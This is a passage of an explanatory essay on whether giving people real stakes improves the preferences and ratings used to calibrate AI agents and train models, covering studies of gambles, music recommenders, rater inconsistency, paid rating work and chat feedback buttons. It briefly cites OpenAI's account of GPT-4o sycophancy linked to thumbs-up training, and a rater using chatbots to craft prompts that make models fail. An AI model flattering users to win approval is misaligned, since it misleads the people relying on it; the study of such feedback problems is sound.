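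Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words, noting that Claude's prompts nearly closed it. But Claude was summarizing choices, so its prompts would be expected to help predict similar choices. Some subjects may have wanted an agent more disciplined than themselves and told it always to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Under the payment rule, subjects benefit from such a prompt if they like the gambles it leads to, but the accuracy score counts it as a failure whenever they later choose differently. The gap between the two agents did tend to be smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's, but the relationship was weak and significant only at the 10 percent level.

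The agent given the choices did better for 46 percent of subjects, the agent given the prompt did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56 percent of subjects had picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Subjects could hardly have done much better, because one extra correct prediction out of 13 raises an agent's score by almost eight points, more than twice the average gap between the agents. Even someone who knew which agent was better at predicting their choices would often have seemed to pick the wrong one. However, subjects also misjudged the agents systematically. Those who picked the agent given the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent given the choices greatly overestimated its advantage.

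A developer could give the agent both the person's choices and the prompt, but would then have to decide which the agent should follow when they conflict. When the two favored different gambles, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time.

Both the choices and the prompts could affect the bonus, so the experiment compares two ways of informing an agent but doesn't measure the effect of stakes. Without a bonus, people might have taken less care with both, and perhaps especially with the prompts, which take more effort. The three-point advantage of choices could therefore be larger or smaller in a product that doesn't pay its users.

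### Seven questions about personality

Giving people a stake in the outcome helps little if they can't tell how their answers will affect it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players. Some participants could personalize ChatGPT's decisions by answering seven questions, such as "selfishness or altruism?", "fairness or efficiency?" and "chaos or boredom?" The researchers had asked ChatGPT beforehand to play each game as a person with each of the 128 possible combinations of answers.

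Participants knew the purpose of the questions but answered them before learning the rules of the games. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues explain in their 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, that this made it harder to answer strategically. It was also harder to tell which answer would help. For example, a participant choosing between chaos and boredom could hardly predict how the answer would affect what ChatGPT offered a stranger in the ultimatum game.

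Participants' answers could affect their pay. The researchers paid each pair for one of 14 interactions, drawn at random, and also randomly chose which of the two players had ChatGPT's support. In the version where ChatGPT played for the supported player half the time, a participant's seven answers therefore had a one-in-four chance of shaping their side of the paid interaction. In other versions, participants chose whether to delegate, and did so about 40 percent of the time. That lowered the chance to about one in five and let anyone who distrusted their own answers play the game themselves.

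Personalization made little difference. Participants were less trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT decided for the other player, whether or not that player had personalized it. They delegated to ChatGPT 39 percent of the time when it was personalized and 40 percent when it wasn't. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how well the AI reflected the other person at 1.94 with personalization and 1.54 without. The main tests concerned people's reactions to the AI, not whether seven answers could predict a player's own decisions. Dvorak and colleagues also had no group that answered the questions without consequences, so their results can't show whether weak incentives or uninformative questions explain the small difference.

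### Clicking to teach a music player

Recommendation systems give people a similar stake every day, because what someone clicks now affects what they see later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to find out whether people change their behavior for this reason. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Participants listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song.

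The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told a third group nothing about the weighting. The player actually picked songs at random for everyone during both sessions, so any differences came from what people believed.

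Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes in a session, an increase of about 40 percent, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 among people who often used services such as Spotify and 1.5 among the rest. Frequent users presumably care more about good recommendations, so this fits the idea that people adjust their feedback more when they have more at stake. Participants who thought the algorithm focused on likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it focused on listening time.

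Cen and colleagues call all of this strategic behavior, but much of it may be honest effort. Someone who expects recommendations has a good reason to press "like" on every song they enjoy instead of only a few. The survey after the experiment gives clearer evidence of misleading signals. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. Another held back likes for songs they enjoyed, to avoid getting too many by the same artist. About 47 percent of participants described changing their behavior for such reasons on real platforms. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

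Neither listener would gain by honestly saying whether they liked the song, because the system uses the answer to decide what to play next. A developer could remove much of the conflict by asking "Do you want more songs like this?" Ellis and Huang's experiment with gambles avoided the problem because the agent later faced the same kind of choice as the subject.

The music experiment comes close to measuring the effect of a stake, because one group's clicks affected their own recommendations and the other group's didn't. But the researchers didn't test which group's clicks better predicted what people later chose to hear. More feedback might have improved the predictions, or the misleading clicks might have made them worse.

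### The missing experiment

To measure what stakes add to calibration, researchers would have to ask everyone the same questions, vary only the consequences, and check the resulting agents against later choices for real money. They could use Ellis and Huang's 13 questions with three randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What participants hear before answering |
|---|---|
| No stake | Your answers won't affect your pay or any agent that acts for you. |
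| Direct payment | We will draw one of your 13 choices and carry it out. |
| Agent | An AI will learn from your answers and make a choice that determines your bonus. |

The researchers would pay the group without a stake a fixed bonus equal to the others' average earnings, and nobody would learn their bonus until the end. A week later, all participants would make 13 new choices, one of which would pay out. Without the delay, people who had just answered carelessly might repeat their answers to appear consistent, which would hide the effect. As in the original experiment, participants shouldn't know that the new choices are a benchmark.

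The researchers would then fit the same kind of agent to each person's answers. Their main measure would be the share of new choices that the agent predicts correctly. They should also compare how often the agent and the person take the riskier gamble, because an agent that takes too many risks can be as accurate as one that takes too few. If Holt and Laury's result carries over, agents fitted to answers given without a stake would take too many risks, at least when the amounts are large.

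Comparing the first two groups would show what ordinary laboratory payment adds. The third group would show what a deployed assistant could offer. If this group's answers predict later choices less well than the directly paid group's, people may be teaching the agent how they would like to choose, much as the players in St. Louis taught an AI to be fair. Real setup screens seldom stress that answers have consequences, so a fourth group could see only a brief note about the agent.

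Ellis and Huang's results imply that accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \, (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.03^2} \approx 390$$

people. Three groups would take about 1,200 people, or nearly 1,500 if a fifth of them don't return after a week. At $12 each, Ellis and Huang's average payment, 1,200 participants would cost about $14,000. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 880 people per group. Much of the variation in accuracy comes from luck on a short test, so doubling the number of new choices to 26 would reduce the 390 to roughly 270.

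All 13 choices together improved predictions by only nine points, so a three-point effect amounts to losing a third of the useful information. An experiment of this size could therefore detect a loss that large but might easily miss a loss of a tenth.

Marketing researchers have already made this comparison for consumer products. They ask people to choose between products with different features and prices, sometimes with a real purchase at stake, and then test how well these choices predict others. According to *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a summary by researchers at the University of Magdeburg (OVGU), real stakes increased the accuracy of predictions by 12 percent across studies with 12,980 participants. The music streaming experiment described earlier, which Wlömert and Eggers report in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, is part of this research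 and involved 2,679 people.

If stakes had the same proportional effect on gambles, an agent that predicts 74 percent of choices with stakes would predict only 66 percent without them, barely more than one that knows nothing about the person. That drop seems too large, because several of the studies of gambles described earlier found little difference between real and imaginary choices when the amounts were small, but the effect could still be large enough to matter.

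As of late 2026, no one appears to have published this experiment with an AI agent. Ellis and Huang mention two studies that collected preferences for language models without incentives, but those studies covered other settings, including help with writing, so their results can't replace results from a group without a stake.

### Carrying out a choice in a real product

A travel assistant could base its setup questions on a trip the user is about to take. It could ask the user to choose a flight from each of five pairs of available flights, then draw one pair at random and book the flight chosen from it. Users might object because their favorite flight may be in a pair that isn't drawn. If the booked flight is worth $20 less to them on average than their favorite, the developer could offer a $25 credit to users who take part. The developer would then learn only about people who accept such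 an offer.

The developer can ask about options it can't deliver. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) proposed a method that requires only one real product. The researcher asks about many imaginary versions of the product and uses the answers to infer what the person would pay for the real one. As in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a randomly drawn price then determines whether the person buys it. In a test with packages built around an iPod, this method predicted purchases substantially better than the standard questions did.

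A booking agent does something similar in ordinary use. Suppose a user's answers about imaginary trips imply that they would pay up to $40 to avoid a long layover. The agent buys the flight with the shorter layover if it costs $30 more, but not if it costs $60 more. The user can't lower the airline's price by misreporting, so answering honestly serves them best as long as the agent interprets the answers correctly and sellers can't find out about the $40. The developer could make the link between answers and bookings clear by telling the user during setup that the answers will guide Friday's booking, and by showing afterwards which answer led to the flight.

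Some choices are too harmful to carry out just to calibrate an AI. Ellis and Huang give the example of an agent told to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, which picks a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Carrying out a randomly drawn choice between two pension plans could do far more damage. Letting the user invest $10 instead would be harmless, but how people invest $10 is a poor guide to how they would make large decisions.

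Other choices can't be carried out on demand. A user can say what an assistant should do if a storm cancels their flight, but the assistant can't act on that answer unless it happens. Carrying out a choice could also harm someone who never agreed to take part. For example, a user might choose between a blunt and a polite email to their landlord, and the landlord would then receive an email sent only to give the choice real consequences. New users also need to be able to make mistakes without serious consequences, because they may not yet know what they want from an assistant, and their first answers are probably the least reliable.

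Letting users cancel a booking prevents much of the harm, but it also removes most of their incentive to answer carefully. If canceling takes a minute, a careless answer wastes only that minute instead of leaving the user with a bad flight. This is usually a sensible trade, and each cancellation also shows the developer a choice the user made about a real flight. A kept booking is harder to interpret, because the user may be satisfied with it or may never have looked at it.

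## Tests of feedback data collected without stakes

Researchers can check existing feedback data for people whose answers to the same question change from day to day or with the wording. These checks can show that answers are unstable, but not whether stakes would have changed them, because the data has no answers given with stakes for comparison.

A rater who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday may have skimmed on Friday, in which case a stake might have helped. If the two answers are about equally good, or the rater has changed their mind, a stake would probably have made little difference. In the *Separated Decisions* experiment, people switched back and forth between gambles even though their choices could pay out. Consistent answers don't show that stakes would make no difference, since Holt and Laury's subjects might have made the same hypothetical choices every week and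 still been more cautious with real money.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much human feedback may not express preferences. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

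Some people form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A rater who is thinking of fairness may like a chatbot's neutral answer about a celebrity, then dislike the same answer a week later because it seems evasive. Raters may also interpret the same question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer honestly and consistently while judging different things. Neither repeating the question nor paying raters for honesty would reveal this.

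Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, the public dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, by finding people who had rated similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They report that the typical rater did this for more than half of the similar prompts they rated. But the chatbots answered some of these prompts differently, and those answers may have deserved different ratings. Of the 136 conflicting pairs they examined more closely, only 65 had identical answers, and in 44 of those both answers came from the same model.

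In one of the 44 cases, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a person rated a correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. The cases were selected because their ratings conflicted, so these figures don't imply that 57 percent of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes.

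The researchers also relied on their own judgement of content, classifying a conflict as a non-attitude when they saw no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting. But PRISM participants often rated up to four answers to the same prompt together. The same plain greeting might get 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a warmer one, so some participants who gave conflicting ratings may have been comparing answers rather than rating at random.

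Carelessness could also explain many of the conflicts. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks and that they vary with the type of content. But a rater can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting, and raters may well skim some types of content more than others. Stakes might therefore still help, though small payments seem unlikely to make raters read a greeting like "Hi there!" more carefully.

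### Harm labels and the choice of raters

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
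| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the security question, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes canceled out and the averages barely moved. A model trained on everyone's ratings would be affected little, while one fitted to each person separately would learn a lot of noise. The reactor prompts are more worrying for a developer because the average changed too. But nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation in people's ratings. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and disabling a shutdown.

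The best-known result from the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. "Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers grouped prompts by theme and calculated, for each rater,

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores, drawn at random}}$$

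A high ratio means that a rater's scores vary a lot within a theme, which can happen without the rater contradicting themselves. For example, a rater has good reason to give 10 to a question about the history of explosives and 95 to a request for bomb instructions. A rater who gives both prompts 90 looks more consistent but may be reacting only to the word "explosives".

The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. If both halves contribute equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. The abstract mistakenly gives the 13.2-point gap as the shift caused by filtering.

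Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The choice of raters therefore matters when panels are small. The stricter verdicts may not be better, because the filter may remove people who make finer distinctions along with people who have no opinion. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

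### Paying someone who has no preference

A respondent's gain from answering honestly depends on how much more they value one option than the other. If they have no preference between A and B, they gain nothing, even if the developer is certain to carry out their choice. They can pick either answer without lying, and no payment rule can make that answer reveal a preference they don't have.

A stake may still prompt the rater to think. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should criticize celebrities might form a view if the answer affected an assistant they used every day. That view could be well considered and useful, but the developer would have helped to create it, and a different question might have led to a different view. More thought doesn't always lead to better answers, as the experiment with very high stakes in Nairobi showed.

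Developers could let raters answer "no preference". Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Under random-choice payment, "no preference" could mean that a coin flip decides between the two options. A rater who values A at $5 more than B, and whose answer has a 1 in 50 chance of counting, would lose 0.5 × $5 × 1/50 = 5 cents on average by choosing the coin flip, while a rater with no preference would lose nothing. The "no preference" answer would also attract people who want to skip the reading, so the developer would still need to check effort, for example with golden questions.

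Repeating questions is a cheap way to find out how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Paying a bonus for matching answers would be unwise, since raters with no opinion could earn it by remembering their first answers.

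### What people say they want from a chatbot

Researchers can also use PRISM to compare people's general priorities with their ratings. Participants first said how important it was to them that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then had several conversations and rated the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants.

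At first sight, the priorities people reported in the survey seem to predict almost nothing about how they scored answers. The researchers measured each quality with a simple feature of the text and tested whether people who cared more about the quality gave that feature more weight. On average, a person whose priority was one standard deviation higher rewarded the matching feature by only 0.09 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, mattered much more. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more points.

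But some of the text measures were poor. The measure of factual accuracy counted numbers and capitalized words, though someone who wants accurate answers has no reason to prefer capitalized words. The measure of safety counted cautious phrases. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how factual or safe each model was, the average effect rose from about 0.1 to 0.93 points. People who said they cared about a quality did tend to prefer models that others thought had it. The apparent gap between what people said they cared about and how they rated models therefore came at least partly from how the researchers measured the qualities.

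People's specific comments were more informative about how they weighed length than their stated general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But such comments barely helped predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model with no information about the individual predicted correctly 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the person's comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities did not detectably improve it. Using a better general model raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

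Chen and colleagues call the ratings revealed preferences, but an economist would hesitate to do so because participants faced no consequences for either their ratings or their stated priorities. If people rate long answers highly because they don't have to use them, comparing the ratings with the priorities can't reveal that bias. Detecting it would require some participants to receive and use only the answer they chose.

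### Changing the question or what people believe

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of wording with a simple game. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving. One stretch might collect a coin while heading the wrong way, and another might collect nothing but make good progress. Nine people in each group answered one of these questions:

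- Which path do you prefer?
- Which path has better immediate outcomes?
- Which path reflects better decision-making?

Asking about immediate outcomes made people pay slightly more attention to the points collected along the way. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how much they favored good decisions. In a second version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers reused the decision-making question and added another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither had a significant effect in the intended direction, though the new question moved people toward judging the quality of the decisions. These results show that wording can matter, but they give little evidence of how much. The statistical test compared individual answers, and many answers from nine people are weaker evidence than the same number from different people.

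People's beliefs about the AI can also affect their feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports an experiment in which some participants watched a video of a self-driving car driving well and others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then chose between pairs of videos in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often. Across all pairings of one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

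This change doesn't make the data bad, because a sensible passenger wants a poor driver to slow down. Raising the stakes would probably increase the video's effect, for example if participants were told that they would ride in the car. The developer needs to give raters an accurate idea of what the car can do, and paying for honest answers wouldn't do that. A change caused by wording is different, because two questions that mean the same thing should get the same answer. But the questions in the grid game didn't mean the same thing, so some of the change may show that people understood them.

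### Choosing who gets a kidney

In the most careful test of repeated answers, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

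For each repeated comparison, the researchers calculated how often a person departed from their own most common answer. The averages ranged from 6 percent for easy comparisons to 20 percent for hard ones. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would depart from their most common answer only about 34 percent of the time over six repetitions, because the most common answer is whichever side came up more often. The participants were much more consistent than coin flippers on the easy comparisons, but by a smaller margin on the hard ones.

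Standard training methods already allow for some inconsistency in people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice that changes one time in five may reflect a steady but weak preference. The formula works less well when the preference itself changes. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found less agreement between models from sessions further apart in time. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted.

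The participants earned $12 an hour, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the changes, since people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can't be distinguished from choices alone. But a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those that reflect what participants had worked out.

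A real stake would be hard to arrange and might not be desirable. Researchers could tell participants that their answers would inform an actual allocation policy, giving them a small chance of influencing it. But a participant with a relative on the waiting list would then have a reason to favor patients like that relative. When a judgement is supposed to be impartial, repeating the question on another day and asking for reasons seems more promising than adding a personal stake.

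### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results appeared in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions, the largest set of hypothetical moral choices proposed as guidance for machines. Visitors saw a self-driving car that couldn't stop and chose who should die, for example its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. The possible victims also differed in number, age, sex and social status. Researchers have since used the data to build models of moral judgement. Keswani and colleagues cite the survey as an example of the usual practice of asking people for their moral preferences only once.

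Respondents risked only a few minutes of their time. No car would act on their answers, and one answer among millions had almost no chance of affecting policy, so it was easy to answer carelessly or to choose whatever felt virtuous. The mouse experiment described earlier is another reason for caution, because people's answers to imaginary dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button when the choice seemed real.

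The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made a different objection in 2020. The survey forced people to choose between victims, so it couldn't record the view that a car should ignore age, sex and status. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it. The survey's creators have defended it as a way to tell policymakers what the public might find hard to accept, and have said they don't want a popular vote to settle the rules.

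That defense is reasonable, but policymakers would still need to know whether people object to a rule or merely picked it over a worse one. Stakes wouldn't solve this, because even in a binding survey, a person who wanted equal treatment would have to choose between a young victim and an old one. Making people choose for the car they ride in every day would also give them a reason to protect passengers at the expense of everyone else.

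### Prices that nobody paid

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked labelers for prices to get more information from their feedback. An ordinary comparison records a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error as one win each, so a developer who must choose between the two improvements can't tell which matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer. They therefore had five labelers compare more than 25,000 pairs of answers and say how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labelers reported that this took only 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison.

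Nobody paid anything, and Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge in a footnote that researchers would ideally collect the money. They nevertheless defend the method as "a well-established tool from experimental economics", validated in hundreds of laboratory and field studies. One work they cite for this, Schmidt and Bijmolt's (2020) meta-analysis *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, examines the gap between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. It combines 77 studies and finds that the gap is larger for more valuable products. Another review, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, covers 159 comparisons in which stated amounts were on average 3.2 times as high as real ones, a much larger gap than the median in the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. Experimental economics gives much less support to the version Whitfill and Slocum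 used than to asking for prices that people may have to pay.

They partly address this by dividing each labeler's prices by the standard deviation of that labeler's prices, which removes the error if the labeler overstates every value by the same factor. A labeler who would really pay $1 for better spelling and $5 for a corrected medical error, but says $3 and $15, still values the second improvement five times as highly. Rescaling doesn't remove the error if labelers exaggerate large values more than small ones, as people do with consumer products. The same labeler might then say $1.50 and $15, which would make the medical correction appear to be worth ten times as much as the spelling. Schmidt and Bijmolt offer some support for the method, since they find that asking for a price directly leads to less overstatement than inferring it from other choices.

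Collecting real money might not have helped. The labelers were judging answers to other people's questions and had already read both versions. Someone who doesn't have the illness in question gains almost nothing from owning the correct medical advice, so an honest bid would be close to zero. But the developer wants to know how much the correction matters to the patient. The stated prices are better understood as ratings of importance, expressed in dollars.

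Prices that labelers state without having to pay them seem useful as ratings of importance. In one test, labelers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices picked the model they preferred 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on wins alone. The same people supplied the prices and the final preferences, both without stakes, so the test shows that their answers are consistent, but not that they would have paid those amounts. A developer who only needs to rank improvements may not need to know what people would pay. A company that wanted to set subscription prices from the same data would need to know, and should ask people who use the product to spend their own money.

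## What raters and users of deployed systems stand to gain or lose

People's feedback now reaches AI companies mainly through paid rating work, buttons in chat products and public websites where visitors vote on answers. Most of what outsiders know about these channels comes from company statements, surveys and interviews with workers. Such evidence shows incentives and poor feedback occurring together, but rarely that one caused the other. A person's main gains from each kind of answer are roughly these:

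| Channel | Careful answer | Careless answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for hourly pay | Lower risk of removal for errors | Lower risk of removal for slowness | Avoids disputes with reviewers and colleagues |
| Rating for pay per task | Lower risk of removal for errors | Higher earnings per hour | Avoids disputes with reviewers and colleagues |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Tiny influence on later models | A few seconds saved | Almost nothing |
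| Side-by-side choices in a chat product | Tiny influence on later models | Reading time saved | Almost nothing |
| Unpaid voting site | Tiny influence on a ranking | Reading time saved | Nothing for most visitors, a lot for a model's maker |
| Voting site that pays a flat reward | No extra reward | More rewards per hour | No extra reward |

### Paid rating

Pay for this work varies widely. GlobalLogic, a contractor, employs people to judge the output of Google's AI products. Its general raters started at $16 an hour and its "super raters", who included teachers and people with doctorates, at $21, according to Bansal's Guardian investigation, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025). According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, super raters once earned $28 to $32, but GlobalLogic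 later hired new ones through other firms for $18 to $22. Experts can earn far more. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, pays an average of $95 an hour, according to its chief executive, quoted in Business Insider. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 and above.

Advertised rates can differ a lot from what raters earn. The median rate on the job board *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) was $50 an hour in early December 2026. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter of those workers also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of all respondents earned anything while they waited. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and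 waits eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. A union's survey may attract workers with complaints, and a job board has reason to display high rates, so the typical rater's pay may well fall between the two medians.

Many data platforms pay by the task, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. Suppose a task pays $5 and takes 20 minutes to do carefully or 10 minutes to do carelessly. A careful rater makes $15 an hour and a careless one makes $30. Hourly pay removes this reward for rushing but gives raters no reason to be careful unless somebody checks their work.

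The main penalty for bad work is removal from the project. If a removed rater loses four weeks' pay, that is $1,740 at the survey's medians. Rushing the $5 task saves ten minutes, worth $2.50 at $15 an hour, so it pays only if it raises the risk of removal by less than about 1 in 700. The threat of removal can therefore be a much stronger incentive than the small bonuses for golden questions described earlier. But it only deters behavior that gets raters removed, and a company can measure slowness more easily than inaccuracy.

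Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who worked for GlobalLogic, said to Bansal that she was first told to put quality ahead of speed. Her managers soon asked why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work.

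At Mercor, software tracks working time to the second. One worker who was afraid of losing his place switched the tracker off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. This protected the quality of his work, but his recorded times made the target look realistic, which could lead the company to keep it or shorten it further.

Raters at GlobalLogic also had a reason to agree with each other. When two of them rated the same case differently, they held a meeting to settle it. One rater told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Discussion can improve accuracy, for example when one rater has found a source that the other missed. But a rater who wants to avoid an unpleasant meeting can guess what most colleagues would say. Google then sees two matching ratings and may not know that anyone disagreed.

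A rater's truthful answer is sometimes "I don't know". In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, although he had no knowledge of either. The note lets a rater be honest, but it does little to improve the model if the company uses the rating and ignores the note. Such assignments are common, since 87 percent of the workers in the union's survey said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

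Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. Data companies forbid this and try to detect it. A retail specialist at Mercor had to write prompts that an AI model couldn't answer. When her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her prompt to make them fail. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

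She was writing prompts, but copying a chatbot's verdict on two answers would take even less effort. The usual checks might not catch this, because raters who consult the same chatbot will nearly always agree with each other and will probably also pass golden questions, which have known answers. The developer would then be paying raters for judgments that came from an existing model.

For many of these raters, pay is nearly the only stake. One told Bansal that they had no idea where their ratings went or how they were used. Google said that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A rater who believes this has little reason to expect an answer to change anything. Most of the workers Bansal interviewed also avoided language models or blocked AI summaries, so they wouldn't benefit from better ones. Some still cared about the people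 who would. Jackson-Artis had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, which she knew little about. As she did, she pictured someone in a car who had just learned of the diagnosis and was searching for the information she was editing.

These accounts make it plausible that short time limits lower the quality of ratings. They don't show by how much, because workers who faced tighter limits often also faced new instructions and harder tasks. A contractor could find out by randomly assigning half its raters 15 minutes per task and the other half 30, then comparing their accuracy on questions with known answers. At $16 an hour, the extra time would cost $4 per task, and the comparison would show how much accuracy the company gains for that money.

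### Buttons in chat products

OpenAI has used clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a reward signal in training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company also tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use before deciding whether to release one.

A single click on a rating button has almost no influence on the model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a hundred left one rating each week, they would leave 5 million ratings a week. A user who would pay $100 for a better model, and whose click had a one in 5 million chance of producing it, would gain 0.002 cents by clicking. People presumably click for other reasons, such as annoyance or gratitude. They have little reason to lie, but the ratings overrepresent people with strong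 reactions.

A rating would matter more to users if it changed their own later chats. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a plan to let users give real-time feedback that directly influences their interactions, which suggests the existing buttons did little of the kind. Users could already change their own chats by writing standing instructions or asking for shorter answers. Someone who asks for a shorter answer without wanting one gets an answer they don't want, so such requests are better evidence of what a user wants than a thumbs-down. If the buttons worked the same way, users would have more reason to press them carefully, but some might click strategically, like the music listeners who held back likes to avoid hearing too much of one artist.

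Side-by-side choices interrupt people who wanted one answer by giving them two to read. They can get back to what they were doing by glancing at both and picking either. If the conversation continues from the chosen answer, they have a small reason to choose well, though they can still use anything they learned from the other one.

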